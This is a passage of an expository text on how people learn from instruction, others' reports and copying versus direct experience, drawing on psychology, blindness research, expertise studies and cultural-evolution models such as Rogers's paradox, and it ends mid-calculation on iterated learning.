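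The researchers modelled two ways this could happen. In the first, a person learns correctly how often each symbol is rewarded, but the advice overrides what she learned when she chooses. In the second, the advice distorts the learning itself, so that results agreeing with it count for more than results contradicting it. Both models reproduced the main behaviour. When the researchers fitted simpler mathematical models to people's choices, the best-fitting one supported the second explanation, a form of confirmation bias.

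Suppose the recommended symbol wins 40 per cent of the time and its rival 60 per cent. A learner counts a win as 1 and a loss as 0, and after each result she moves her estimate for that symbol a tenth of the way towards it, as in the mushroom example. Her estimates will hover around the correct values of 0.4 and 0.6. If the advice overrides these estimates without changing them, she can choose well as soon as she stops trusting it.

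Now suppose that, for the recommended symbol, wins move her estimate twice as far and losses only half as far. Her estimate, v, will settle where the average upward and downward movements are equal:

0.4 × 0.2 × (1 − v) = 0.6 × 0.05 × v

This gives v ≈ 0.73, so the worse symbol now seems better than its rival. More practice won't correct the mistake while she keeps weighing results this way. Even if someone tells her the advice was false, her estimate will stay distorted until new experience brings it down.

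In both of Doll and colleagues' models, the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, helps to represent the advice, while the striatum, deeper in the brain, learns from rewards. *The Role of Frontostriatal Systems in Instructed Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes an experiment in which researchers stimulated the prefrontal cortex with a weak electric current. People who received the type of current meant to increase activity there took longer to unlearn inaccurate instructions. This supports the idea that the prefrontal cortex contributes to the bias, but it doesn't settle which model is right.

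### What a demonstration suggests about everything else

Correct teaching can also discourage learners from finding things out. In an experiment that Elizabeth Bonawitz and colleagues published in 2011, an adult showed some preschool children one function of a toy that had several. According to *Teaching in hunter–gatherer infancy*, these children focused almost entirely on that function. Children who saw no demonstration were more likely to explore the toy and discover its other functions. Bonawitz and colleagues also found that children explored more if the adult seemed to discover the function by accident, or broke off the lesson just after showing it, so seeing the function was not enough by itself to stop them exploring.

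The children may have been making a sensible inference about the teacher. Suppose a child thinks a toy is equally likely to have one function or several. A helpful adult who knows the toy would certainly show just one function if it had only one, but might do so only one time in five if it had more. By Bayes' rule, seeing the adult show one function raises the probability that the toy has only one from 50 per cent to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1), or 83 per cent. If an adult who doesn't know the toy makes it squeak by accident, the child learns much less about what else it does. The inference saves time when the teacher has shown everything important, but when she hasn't, it misleads the child and gives them less reason to look for what is missing.

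Teachers can reduce this problem by changing how they teach. *Pedagogy Does Not Necessarily Constrain Exploration* (2025) cites evidence that a teacher's open-ended questions can pass on useful knowledge without discouraging further exploration. Wording also matters. *A Diverse and Flexible Teaching Toolkit Facilitates the Human Capacity* describes an experiment in which children were more likely to copy inefficient actions when an adult presented them as a group custom ("this is how we do it") than as one person's habit ("this is how she always does it").

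Leaving learners to explore can be much worse, however, when they are unlikely to find the pattern alone. In *The Dramatic Impact of Explicit Instruction on Learning to Read*, people learned a new writing system either with explicit instruction or by discovery, and those in the discovery group still performed poorly after hours of training. Unlike a toy with a few functions, a writing system has too many regularities for most people to find quickly. The paper also discusses a study in which children were taught to run a fair experiment by changing one thing at a time. They had an immediate advantage over children who had to discover this themselves, and they could also apply the lesson when judging science-fair posters. Other studies suggest that the advantage of instruction may fade and that discovery eventually produces more robust knowledge.

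### Events too rare for one person to see

People who learn from their own results can also miss things, especially rare ones. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) gave 100 students choices between pairs of gambles. Half the students read the possible payoffs and their probabilities. The other half could press two buttons as often as they liked to see sample payoffs, then chose one to play for real money. Each student faced three of the six problems below, so each percentage comes from 25 people.

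| Option with the higher average payoff | Other option | Chose the first option after reading the odds | Chose the first option after sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of winning 4 | Win 3 for sure | 36% | 88% |
| 20% chance of winning 4 | 25% chance of winning 3 | 64% | 44% |
| Lose 3 for sure | 10% chance of losing 32 | 64% | 28% |
| Lose 3 for sure | 80% chance of losing 4 | 28% | 56% |
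| 10% chance of winning 32 | Win 3 for sure | 48% | 20% |
| 2.5% chance of winning 32 | 25% chance of winning 3 | 64% | 12% |

The two groups' percentages differed by 36 points on average. In every problem, rare outcomes seemed to matter less to the students who sampled than to those who read the odds. In the first problem, the rare outcome was winning nothing, and students who had only read about it were much more likely to avoid the gamble. Psychologists call this difference the description–experience gap.

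Much of it comes from how little the students sampled. In the fifth problem, the median student tried the risky button seven times. The chance of missing the prize of 32 in seven tries is 0.9^7, or about 48 per cent. If all 25 students had made seven tries, we would expect about 12 to miss it, but 18 did. Some of the excess may be bad luck, but at least half the students made seven tries or fewer, and someone who stops after three has a 73 per cent chance of missing the prize. It takes 29 tries to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it. The students would all have known about the prize if they had read a sentence stating the odds.

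The advantage of a report grows as events become rarer. Hertwig and colleagues cite official American figures showing that about one child in 14,000 has a seizure after a vaccination against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. A doctor who has vaccinated 1,000 children has about a 93 per cent chance of never having seen one. She would need to vaccinate about 42,000 to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing one. Hardly any doctor could learn this risk from her own patients, but a health authority can find it by combining many doctors' records.

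Relying on a rule instead of one's own results can therefore be an advantage. A worker who skips a safety check fifty times without an accident has experience suggesting that the check is unnecessary. Shimoff and Matthews, writing for the US Army, pointed out that instructions are useful when mistakes are dangerous, and that learner drivers cannot be left to discover the consequences of reckless driving.

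Knowing the odds does not guarantee a good decision, though. Averaged across the six problems, students who read the odds chose the option with the higher average payoff 51 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for those who sampled. This is a small benefit, although a cautious person may have good reasons to accept a lower average payoff. People who read the odds often choose as if rare outcomes were more likely than they are. Their own experience can soon outweigh what they read. When people choose repeatedly between losing 1 for sure and a one-in-20 chance of losing 20, they tend to take the sure loss at first, but start to favour the gamble after seeing the results of fewer than five rounds.

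Craig Fox and Liat Hadar objected in 2006 that the gap might be mostly sampling error, with people who sample seeing too few rare events rather than undervaluing them. Barron and Ursino took up this objection in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* (2013) and looked for other causes. The largest body of evidence comes from *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018), which covers more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people. Small samples were the largest cause of the gap, but it persisted when sampling error had almost disappeared. The gap also varied with the structure of the problem. When people chose between a risky option and a safe one, they seemed to weigh probabilities differently depending on whether they had been told them or had learned them by sampling.

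### Learning what to fear

Warnings can produce some of the same bodily reactions as a painful experience. *Social modulation of decision-making* summarises research by Andreas Olsson and Elizabeth Phelps in which some people received unpleasant shocks with an image, some watched another person's distress, and others were only told that the image was dangerous. All three groups showed fear responses when they could see the image. When the researchers hid it by flashing it briefly and immediately covering it with another, people who had received shocks or watched someone else still reacted, but those who had only heard the warning did not. The warning seems to have worked only when people could consciously recognise the danger.

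Brain scans also suggest that words affect only part of this learning. In *Instructed knowledge shapes feedback-driven aversive learning in striatum and orbitofrontal cortex* (2016), people learned which of two cues came before something unpleasant, and the cues later swapped roles. Telling people about the swap changed learning-related activity in the striatum and the orbitofrontal cortex, an area behind the eyes, but not in the amygdala, a region important for fear.

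Watching another person suffer isn't always enough to teach a specific fear. *Observational learning of fear in real time procedure* (2020) studied 35 pairs of male friends. In each pair, one friend watched the other receive shocks after one cue but never after a second. All the observers reacted strongly when their friends were shocked, but later only those who had worked out which cue predicted the shock showed a stronger skin response to that cue than to the safe one.

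A written account can sometimes substitute for watching. *Learning via instructions about observations* (Kasran, Hughes and De Houwer, 2022) compared people who watched someone react to various images with people who only read about the reactions. Two experiments, with 268 and 260 people, measured whether participants came to like or dislike the images. Two more, with 60 and 190 people, measured fear. Reading changed people's responses in all four experiments, but the results were mixed on whether it worked as well as watching.

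Watching others can also prevent fear. *How observing others influences the subsequent acquisition of fear of bodily sensations* (2026) describes an experiment by Susan Mineka and Michael Cook with rhesus monkeys. Some monkeys first watched another monkey behave calmly around a snake. When they later saw a monkey react fearfully to the snake, they acquired less fear than usual, or none at all. This could keep a monkey from fearing harmless snakes, but could also make it slower to learn from another monkey's warning about a dangerous one.

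## What people know of things they never sensed or practised (1985–2026)

A student who has read a rule about a telegraph key can still test it by pressing the key. People born blind can't check what they're told about colour by looking, and people born deaf can't check what they're told about sound by listening. What they know about colour or sound therefore shows how much people can learn from others' words when they permanently lack one kind of experience.

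### How a blind child looks at things

Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman studied the early words of blind children, above all a girl called Kelli, in *Language and Experience: Evidence from the Blind Child* (1985). Kelli began using "look" and "see" at about the same age as sighted children. To find out what she meant by them, the researchers gave her instructions. When they told her to look up, she kept her head still and raised her hands, whereas blindfolded sighted children turned their faces towards the ceiling. When they asked her to touch an object without looking at it, she tapped or stroked it. When they then said she could look at it, she felt it all over.

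For Kelli, looking at something meant exploring it with her hands, but she knew that other people looked differently. When the researchers asked her to let her mother see a toy, she held it up instead of putting it in her mother's hands. Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) recount in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* that at four she also understood that physical objects have colours but thoughts do not, and that only eyes can detect colour. She knew the colours of some familiar things, including milk, grass and her golden dog.

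Kelli, who was blind, could connect "look" with handling things because her mother often said it when something was within reach. That doesn't explain how she told "look" apart from "touch". Landau and Gleitman suggested that she learned part of the difference from grammar. People say "Let's see if there's any milk" but not "Let's touch if there's any milk", so a listener can infer that seeing is a way of finding things out. Kelli's case shows that a person can learn a good deal about seeing without ever having seen, though one child can't establish how blind children generally learn these words.

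### Elephants with fur

People around Kelli talked about her dog and the family's milk every day. Kim and colleagues tested knowledge of animals that most blind people have never touched. They recruited 20 adults who had been blind from birth and 20 sighted adults of similar age and education, plus 35 sighted people tested online for comparison. In one task, participants sorted cards with the names of 30 animals, in Braille or print, into piles by shape, by skin texture and by colour. For every pair of animals, the researchers counted how many people in each group had put them in the same pile, and then compared the groups.

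They also measured how easy each feature is to put into words, using the labels that sighted people gave their piles. Their index is the probability that two labels picked at random are the same. If eight people call a pile "white" and two call it "pale", the index is (8 × 7 + 2 × 1) / (10 × 9), or 0.64. In the table, a correlation of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

| Feature | Ease of putting into words | Correlation between blind and sighted groups | Average blind person's correlation with the sighted group | Average sighted person's correlation with the sighted group |
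|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| Skin texture | 0.17 | 0.77 | 0.44 | 0.74 |
| Colour | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.53 |

Blind people did worst on colour, although it is the easiest feature to describe, so they probably didn't learn what animals look like mainly by remembering descriptions. Their mistakes suggest that they often worked out an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it was. Thirty per cent said that elephants have fur and half said that hippos do, which is a sensible guess about a mammal. Asked which of a parrot, an ostrich and a giraffe had the most different shape, most sighted people chose the parrot, while most blind people chose the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird. This kind of reasoning can work better than eyesight. Fifty-five per cent of the blind participants said that sharks have scales, compared with 20 per cent of the sighted,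 most of whom said skin. Sharks do have scales, but they are too fine to see easily. Colour is harder to infer, because swans, sheep and polar bears are all white but are not closely related.

A simpler explanation for the poor results on colour may be that sighted people rarely mention animals' colours, even though they are easy to describe, because they have little reason to tell each other that crows are black. Kim and colleagues knew of no evidence that people talk about animals' colours less than their shapes. But *Visual experience modulates the sensitivity to the distributional history of words* (Anceresi, Gatti and colleagues, 2024) describes a reanalysis by Molly Lewis and others, which used statistics on which words appear in similar contexts. These statistics predicted both groups' judgements about the animals, but they predicted colour less well than shape, and only for the blind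 group. Blind people do learn the colours that others mention. Most agree that school buses are yellow, for example, which they could hardly have inferred. They probably remember some descriptions and infer the rest, but the experiment doesn't show in what proportion.

### Facts without understanding, or the reverse

Locke thought a blind person might learn to say that marigolds are yellow while believing that "yellow" referred to their texture. On this view, blind people can pick up isolated facts about colour but can't understand them. Judy Kim, Marina Bedny and two colleagues tested both claims in *Shared Understanding of Color among Sighted and Blind Adults* (2021), with 20 people blind from birth and 19 sighted people. *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly* (Barratt, 2021) reports that when participants named the usual colours of 54 objects, only half the blind participants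 said that bananas were yellow, while almost all the sighted ones did.

The researchers also asked how likely two objects of the same type were to have the same colour. Blind and sighted people both thought two strawberries or two stop signs would probably match, but that two books might well not. Participants might have heard about the colours of these things, so another experiment used invented objects. Participants imagined visiting a remote island where people used green gems called "Enlys" as a source of power and yellow devices called "Kanpas" to spray chemicals at home. They then judged whether the next gem or sprayer would have the same colour. Blind people had been slightly less confident than sighted people that familiar natural things would match, but the researchers found no such difference with the invented objects.

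Blind and sighted people also gave similar explanations. About half of each group attributed the colours of things like stop signs to convention, and a quarter said that the colour made the object easier to see. Blind people could give a reasonable explanation even for a colour that sighted people would call wrong. Indiana Public Media's *How Blind and Sighted People Understand Color* (2022) mentions one who said that polar bears were black to absorb heat and stay warm.

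In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025) asked 19 blind and 59 sighted adults how many colours various manufactured objects would have. The objects came in pairs of similar shape, such as a fairy tale book and an instruction manual, or fruit sweets and mild painkillers. Both groups expected more colours when colour serves the object's function, and the difference was about the same size in each group. A sighted participant explained the estimate for fairy tale books by saying, "The ones we own are colorful." A blind participant reasoned that the books were for children and that colours catch their attention. Sighted participants still agreed more closely with one another than with blind participants, presumably because sighted people could remember particular books.

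These results are roughly the opposite of what Locke expected. Blind people often didn't know individual facts about colour but understood how colour works. One reason is that people have to hear and remember each arbitrary fact, while a general principle, such as that warning signs are coloured to make them noticeable, also applies to signs nobody has mentioned to them.

Blind people also know how colours relate to one another. When some of them rate how similar colours are, their answers produce the same colour wheel as sighted people's answers. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018), in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, found that people blind from early life also judge red to be heavier than yellow, though less strongly than sighted people do.

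These experiments don't show that blind people know what red looks like, which was Locke's main point. In the Harvard Gazette (2019), the neuroscientist Alfonso Caramazza compared how blind people learn about red to how everyone learns about quarks. Physicists know a great deal about quarks although nobody has seen one. In the terms used for the mushroom forager, the experiments test knowledge of facts, relations and explanations, but not phenomenal knowledge.

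### Two stores of colour knowledge

People can learn about colour by seeing it or by hearing about it, and the brain might store these two kinds of knowledge in different places. In *Two Forms of Knowledge Representations in the Human Brain*, Wang, Men and colleagues (2020) tested this by scanning blind and sighted people while they thought about the colours of fruit and vegetables. They checked whether items with similar colours produced similar patterns of brain activity. In an area that stores colour knowledge, the pattern for a strawberry should be more like the pattern for a tomato than the one for a cucumber.

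According to *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* (Ostarek and Bottini, 2021), Wang and colleagues found this relationship in part of the visual cortex that processes colour, but only in sighted people. An area towards the front of the temporal lobe, at the side of the brain, showed it in both groups. Blind people must have learned these colours from others, so Wang and colleagues took the temporal area to hold knowledge derived from language. Sighted people seem to have both this store and a sensory one. In another experiment, people judged how similar colour words were. Activity in the visual area tracked these similarities in sighted people, while activity in language-related areas did so in blind people.

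Brain scans can show that activity matches a colour, but not that the person needs that activity to know the colour. Brain damage provides another kind of evidence, because some patients who can no longer see colours can still say what colour things are, as one would expect if a second store had survived. Ostarek and Bottini warn that such patients might only be remembering that the word "grass" goes with "green", so researchers need tests that can't be passed that way.

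The two stores also seem to work together. *Object knowledge representation in the human visual cortex requires a connection* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports on 33 stroke patients whose damage had mostly spared the visual area. Patients with more damage to the nerve fibres linking this area to the temporal language area had weaker colour patterns in the visual area when they looked at grey pictures of fruit, and did worse on tests of what colour things are. This was still true when the researchers allowed for the overall size of the damage. So even people who have seen bananas all their lives may rely partly on language to know that they are yellow. But language is not essential for every animal, since *Object color knowledge representation occurs in the macaque brain* (Zhao, Xin and colleagues, 2024) found that macaques' brains also represent the colours of objects.

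### What changes when a sense is missing

If blind people learn more from language, they may also become more sensitive to its patterns. Anceresi and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which 21 blind and 21 sighted Italians heard real and made-up words and decided as fast as they could which were real. For each real word, the researchers used a large body of text to calculate its average similarity to the five words used most like it. Both groups recognised words faster when this similarity was higher, but the effect was stronger in blind people. An increase of 0.1 shortened response times by an estimated 3.6 per cent or so for blind people and 2.5 per cent for sighted people. The difference between the groups was only just statistically significant, so the result needs to be replicated.

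Blind adults may also connect seeing with their hands, as Kelli did. In *Memory and Representation of Vision-Related Verbs in Early Blind Individuals*, Dutriaux and Bottini (2025) asked 25 blind and 25 sighted people to memorise phrases such as "to take a guitar" and "to see a guitar", with their hands either resting on a table or held behind their backs. Both groups remembered phrases about manual actions less well when they had learned them with their hands behind their backs. The theory behind the experiment predicted the same effect for phrases about seeing, but only in blind people. Posture did affect only the blind group's memory for these phrases, but they remembered them *better* when their hands had been behind their backs. This suggests some connection between vision verbs and the hands, although the effect was the opposite of the one predicted.

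A missing sense seems to have a clearer effect on young children's vocabulary. Campbell, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers*, used parents' reports of which words their children said or signed. They matched each of 36 blind children with two sighted children who had equally large vocabularies. The blind children said fewer highly visual words, such as "blue" and "see". Deaf children who signed were less likely than hearing children to produce words about sound, such as "hear". Some children in both groups used such words before the age of two, so children can learn these words without the sense. Sensory experience seems to make the words easier to learn, or perhaps just more useful to say. By adulthood much of the difference may have gone. In an experiment that Campbell and colleagues cite, deaf signers felt sounds as vibrations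 and could describe 95 per cent of them.

### Talking like a physicist

Blind people learn about colour by living among people who talk about it. The British sociologist Harry Collins thinks that people can learn the language of a skilled practice in much the same way. In *Rethinking Expertise* (2007), he and Robert Evans call this ability interactional expertise. Someone who has it can discuss surgery or physics as fluently as a practitioner, and make equally good judgements in conversation, without being able to do the work. They call the ability to do the work contributory expertise. Collins and Evans think that gaining interactional expertise takes long immersion in conversation with practitioners, and that reading isn't enough because practitioners say many things that never appear in print.

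Collins, Evans and colleagues tested the idea with several versions of Alan Turing's imitation game, described in *Experiments with Interactional Expertise* (2006). A judge who has some ability types questions to two hidden people, one who also has it and one who is pretending, and then decides which is which. When colour-blind people pretended to have normal colour vision, judges generally couldn't identify them. When people with normal colour vision pretended to be colour-blind, colour-blind judges usually caught them. Collins and Evans had predicted this difference, because colour-blind people hear others talk about colour all their lives, while few other people hear much about being colour-blind. People without perfect pitch also failed when they pretended to have it, so the judges were capable of spotting a pretender.

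Most colour-blind people can see some colours, however, so they did not have to rely only on what others said. *Colour-emotion associations in individuals with red-green colour blindness* (2021), by Jonauskaite, Camenzind and colleagues, helps to separate what they see from what they have heard. The paper describes earlier studies in which people with red-green colour blindness arranged colours by similarity. When they were given patches of colour, they arranged them from blue to yellow and from light to dark. When they were given only the names, they also used a scale from red to green, as other people do. They had apparently learned from language about a contrast they could barely see, if at all. In the paper's own experiment, 64 colour-blind men linked colours with much the same emotions as 66 other men did.

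Collins also played the game himself. He had spent more than thirty years among physicists trying to detect gravitational waves, which are tiny ripples in space, but had never worked as a physicist. He and a gravitational-wave physicist answered the same technical questions in writing. One question was whether a laser detector could pick up a wave that made a ring of particles grow and shrink without changing its shape. Nine other physicists in the field read both sets of answers. Seven could not tell which answers were his, and two thought Collins was the physicist.

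This is impressive, but Collins was one person answering a few questions that called for explanation rather than calculation. More questions might have given him away. The test covered only what he could put into words, and he accepts that he couldn't have built a detector or analysed its data. He had also visited the laboratories and seen the equipment, so his case doesn't show what someone can learn from talk alone.

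The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus objected that some judgements can't be separated from practice. In *Interactional Expertise and Embodiment* (2007), an exchange with Collins and Evan Selinger, he argued that a person could master the way surgeons talk and still not understand surgery, because she couldn't tell thousands of different cuts apart or judge which one a patient needed. Rodrigo Ribeiro and Francisco Lima, in *The Value of Practice* (2016), also deny that the games establish Collins's claim. They argue that people's understanding of a practice depends on the kind of contact they have had with it, and that someone who has only talked about it does not judge as practitioners do, even in conversation. Collins accepts that the talker can't operate, so the disagreement is over whether she could advise a surgeon as well as another surgeon could. A game of general questions doesn't test that.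 A better test would give the talker and a surgeon a new case with a known outcome and compare their advice.

Collins's most striking example is Madeleine, a patient whom the neurologist Oliver Sacks described in *The Man Who Mistook His Wife for a Hat* (1985). She was born blind and with cerebral palsy, and at sixty she had never used her hands, even to read Braille. She had learned from books that other people read to her, and Sacks found her fluent and well informed. Collins concluded that a person needs very little bodily activity to master a language. Selinger replied that Madeleine still had a body, that she could feel things, and that other people had moved her around all her life.

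Sixty years of listening had made Sacks's patient fluent and taught her a great deal about the world, but she learned to use her hands only by using them. Sacks asked the nurses to leave her food slightly out of reach, much as the Balearic islanders did with their children's dinner. One day she grew hungry enough to reach out and take a bagel. She then began to explore objects by touch, learned to recognise them, and eventually became a sculptor.

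### The senses that remain

Everyone in these studies had some senses left, and these may have supplied some of the knowledge that seems to come from language. Ostarek and Bottini point out that a blind person can understand "glimmer" partly because glimmering things are often smooth, and "stare" because staring takes effort and attention. People can also learn shapes directly by touch. Xu, Vignali and colleagues (2023), in *Similar object shape representation encoded in the inferolateral occipitotemporal cortex*, found that blind and sighted people represent the shapes of objects similarly in the same part of the brain. People born without hands can understand and remember hand movements as well as anyone else, but they have watched other people's hands since infancy, so seeing may have replaced doing without much help from words.

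Colour is a better test of what language can teach because only sight can detect it. A blind person could still link colours to sensations she does have, as Locke's blind man linked scarlet to the sound of a trumpet. The brain scans are evidence against this as a general explanation, because they showed blind people's colour knowledge in areas associated with language and abstract ideas, not in those for hearing or touch. The evidence that words can teach people about colour is therefore fairly strong.

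But the words still have to connect with things the listener knows. A blind woman who explains that stop signs are red so that drivers notice them already knows about roads, danger and what it is like to have something catch her attention. She has touched signs or other flat metal things, and has heard cars go past. These studies show that language can make up for one missing sense in someone who has the others.

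No human case comes much closer to learning from words alone. Helen Keller lost her sight and hearing at 19 months, but she learned the word "water" by touch, when her teacher spelled it into one of her hands while water ran over the other. A person with no senses could not learn from other people either, because she would have no way to receive their words.

Collins, who makes the strongest claims for learning through talk, limits them to individuals. He thinks one person can learn a community's language with very little use of her own body, but that the language itself depends on what most members' bodies let them do. Blind people can learn about red only because others can see it and talk about it.

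## What happens when everyone copies and no one checks (1988–2026)

Blind people would learn much less about colour if nearly everyone around them stopped looking and only repeated what others said. In 1988 the American anthropologist Alan Rogers used an imaginary animal, the snerdwump, to work out how much of a population would copy others instead of learning directly if each member did what benefited it most.

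### Rogers's paradox

*Does Biology Constrain Culture?* (Rogers, 1988) begins with the eating habits of rats. Rats try unfamiliar foods, which has helped them spread over much of the world but sometimes poisons them. A rat that copied its elders would be poisoned less often but would never discover a new food. The paper's imaginary animals, called snerdwumps, face the same choice: some learn about their environment alone, at some loss of fitness, and others copy a random member of the previous generation.

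In a slightly simplified version of his model, the right behaviour earns b and the wrong one earns nothing. A snerdwump that learns alone always finds the right behaviour but pays c, so it earns b − c. Copying is free. Between one generation and the next, there is a chance u that the environment changes and makes all the old behaviour wrong. Let p be the share of copiers in the population and q the chance that a copier is right. A copier is right only if the environment has stayed the same and the snerdwump it copied was either a lone learner or a copier who was right:

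q = (1 − u) × [(1 − p) + p × q]

Solving for q gives:

q = (1 − u)(1 − p) / (1 − (1 − u)p)

In Rogers's own version, a wrong behaviour lowers the payoff by b, and a disturbed environment is equally likely to end up in either of two states. A copier's average payoff is the same.

Suppose the environment changes in one generation out of ten (u = 0.1) and learning on one's own reduces the benefit by 30 per cent (c = 0.3b). The table shows what happens as copying spreads.

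| Share of copiers | Copier's average payoff | Lone learner's payoff | Population's average payoff | Share of population who are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 0.90b | 0.70b | 0.70b | 100% |
| 50% | 0.82b | 0.70b | 0.76b | 91% |
| 74% | 0.70b | 0.70b | 0.70b | 78% |
| 90% | 0.47b | 0.70b | 0.50b | 53% |

The first copiers do very well, because almost everyone they could copy has recently checked the environment. Copiers therefore have more offspring and become more common, until they make up about 74 per cent of the population. By then, so many snerdwumps are copying other copiers that the advantage disappears. Everyone gains 0.7b on average, the same as if nobody copied. Biologists call this Rogers's paradox, because people usually assume that culture makes a species more successful.

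The population would do best with about half its members copying, but at that point any lone learner can still gain by switching to copying. When 74 per cent copy, more than a fifth of the population is wrong, but this doesn't show in the average payoff because what copiers save by not learning for themselves exactly offsets their mistakes. A more stable environment doesn't raise the average payoff. If u falls to 0.05, the share of copiers rises to about 88 per cent and everyone still earns 0.7b.

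The outcome can be even worse when individuals copy only their neighbours. In *Rogers' Paradox Recast and Resolved*, Rendell, Fogarty and Laland (2009) simulated 6,400 individuals on a grid. Under some conditions, copying spread even though it left the population worse off than if everyone had learned alone, but under others it left the population better off.

Real people may not copy as readily as snerdwumps. *Higher frequency of social learning in China than in the West* notes that several research groups have found that people in laboratory experiments copy less than they should to maximize their earnings. Economists' models, however, predict that when everyone can see the results of exploring, people will leave it to others and groups will explore too little. Some experiments found less exploration in groups, but *Social learning and exploration–exploitation dilemma in decision-making*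 describes the evidence as mixed.

### Copying first and checking afterwards

Rogers listed several things his model left out. His copiers didn't prefer successful individuals or behaviour that worked, couldn't improve what they copied, and couldn't decide when to copy and when to learn alone. Most later research on the paradox adds one of these missing features.

*Critical social learning* (Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda, 2007) models individuals who copy first, test what they copied, and learn alone only if it fails. If everyone in the example above does this, they all end up with the right behaviour. Nine times out of ten, the copied behaviour still works and earns b. Otherwise, the individual learns alone and earns 0.7b. The average is 0.9 × b + 0.1 × 0.7b = 0.97b, if testing itself doesn't reduce earnings.

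The benefit can be even larger when learning alone is unreliable. In the main example in *Model 18*, a teaching simulation of both models, someone who learns alone finds the right behaviour only half the time. The environment stays the same nine times out of ten. If everyone copies critically, the long-run share who are right, q, satisfies:

q = 0.9q + (1 − 0.9q) × 0.5

The first term covers people who copied something that still works, and the second covers people who found the answer themselves after what they copied failed. This gives q = 0.91. Members of the population are right far more often than any of them would be alone, because they keep copied behaviour that works and try again when it doesn't.

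All this depends on how much each test takes away from a critical copier's earnings. In the first example, a plain copier living among critical copiers earns 0.9b, because everyone it could copy was right in the previous generation. If each test takes away 0.05b, critical copiers earn 0.92b and plain copiers can't spread. If each test takes away 0.1b, critical copiers earn only 0.87b and plain copiers start to spread, even though a population of critical copiers would still be much better off than one in which nobody copied. The threshold in this example is 0.07b per test. Enquist and colleagues found that critical copying can also be displaced under other conditions, such as a highly variable environment or very inaccurate copying.

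A test also has to show when something is wrong. Rendell and colleagues assume that an individual can tell when a behaviour doesn't suit the environment without knowing which behaviour would. A cook can check a recipe this way by tasting the soup, but a mushroom forager can't safely check a mushroom by eating it, so she has to consult someone who has studied the species.

### The tournament that copiers won

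Rogers's model contains only two strategies. *Why Copy Others?* (Rendell, 2010) describes a computer tournament that allowed many more. Rendell and his colleagues offered €10,000 for the best strategy and received 104 entries. Each simulated individual could choose from 100 behaviours. A few had far higher payoffs than the rest, and the payoffs changed over time. In each round, an individual could try a new behaviour at random, observe someone else's, or use one it already knew. It received a payoff only when it used a behaviour, so a round spent on either kind of learning earned nothing. Individuals who earned more were more likely to have offspring, who inherited their strategy.

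The winning entry, called "discountmachine", learned almost entirely by observing others and gave less weight to older information. Kevin Laland, one of the organisers, told Science News that social learning "annihilates" learning alone. When the organisers altered the winner so that it could learn only by trying things itself, it finished last among the ten finalists.

Copying took no less time than learning alone in this tournament, and it often failed. In the first stage, 53 per cent of observations taught the observer no new behaviour, usually because it already knew the one it saw. Copying was still worthwhile because other individuals used the best behaviour they knew. Suppose a behaviour chosen at random yields 10 on average. Someone who knows five behaviours will use the best of them, which yields about 23 on average under the kind of distribution the organisers used. An observer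 can therefore get the best of five behaviours from a single observation. When the organisers removed this selection of the best behaviours, copying did badly.

The result only seems to contradict Rogers, because the tournament rewarded strategies for spreading, not for making the population better off. When the organisers ran populations in which everyone used the same strategy, the strategies that had done best in the tournament generally produced the lowest average payoffs. Pure copiers needed somebody else to introduce new behaviours. In the original simulations, copying errors introduced some, since a copier occasionally picked up a random behaviour instead of the one it saw. Without these errors, populations made up only of copiers couldn't keep their payoffs high. "Discountmachine" still won when other strategies were present to introduce new behaviours.

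The tournament does challenge another prediction of models like Rogers's, that copiers and lone learners will settle into a stable mixture. The winner almost completely displaced a version of itself that learned only by trial, unless the environment changed extremely fast. Populations that did more of their learning by copying also had slightly higher average payoffs among the finalists, but much lower ones among weak strategies. So even without testing, copying can help a population if someone supplies several options and those being copied have already chosen among them.

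Miu, Rendell and colleagues (2024), in *The refinement paradox and cumulative cultural evolution*, held a second tournament in which individuals could also use a turn to improve a behaviour they knew. Copying again did well. Improving a behaviour raised its payoff for everyone who later copied it, but usually wasn't worthwhile for the individual who improved it. Strategies that improved behaviours only under certain conditions did best while there was still much to improve. Once the population's behaviours were highly refined, simple copiers thrived.

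### Chains that drift towards what learners expect

Snerdwumps copy behaviour exactly, but people interpret what they hear in the light of what they already believe. Thomas Griffiths and Michael Kalish studied the effect of such interpretation in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning with Bayesian Agents* (2007). In iterated learning, each learner in a chain learns from the output of the one before. Griffiths and Kalish assumed that all the learners start with the same prior beliefs and update them by Bayes' rule. Each learner then picks a hypothesis at random, according to the updated probabilities, and uses it to produce examples for the next learner. If she gives a hypothesis a probability of 70 per cent after updating, she has a 70 per cent chance of picking it.

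They proved that such a chain converges to the prior, whatever the first learner believed. The proof has two steps. First, suppose that in some generation the probability that a teacher holds each hypothesis equals its prior probability. Her examples will then be distributed exactly as the next learner expects before hearing any. Updating on these examples changes individual beliefs but leaves their average at the prior, so the next generation will have the same probabilities. Second, if every hypothesis could produce any of the possible examples, the chain gradually loses all trace of where it started. It must therefore settle on the only probabilities that stay the same from generation to generation, which are those of the prior.

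Two hypotheses are enough to see the drift. Say one is true but seems unlikely, so everyone gives it a prior probability of 0.2. The first teacher knows it is true. Each teacher gives one report, which matches what she believes 90 per cent of the time. A learner who hears a report in favour of the truth raises her belief in it to:

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.69

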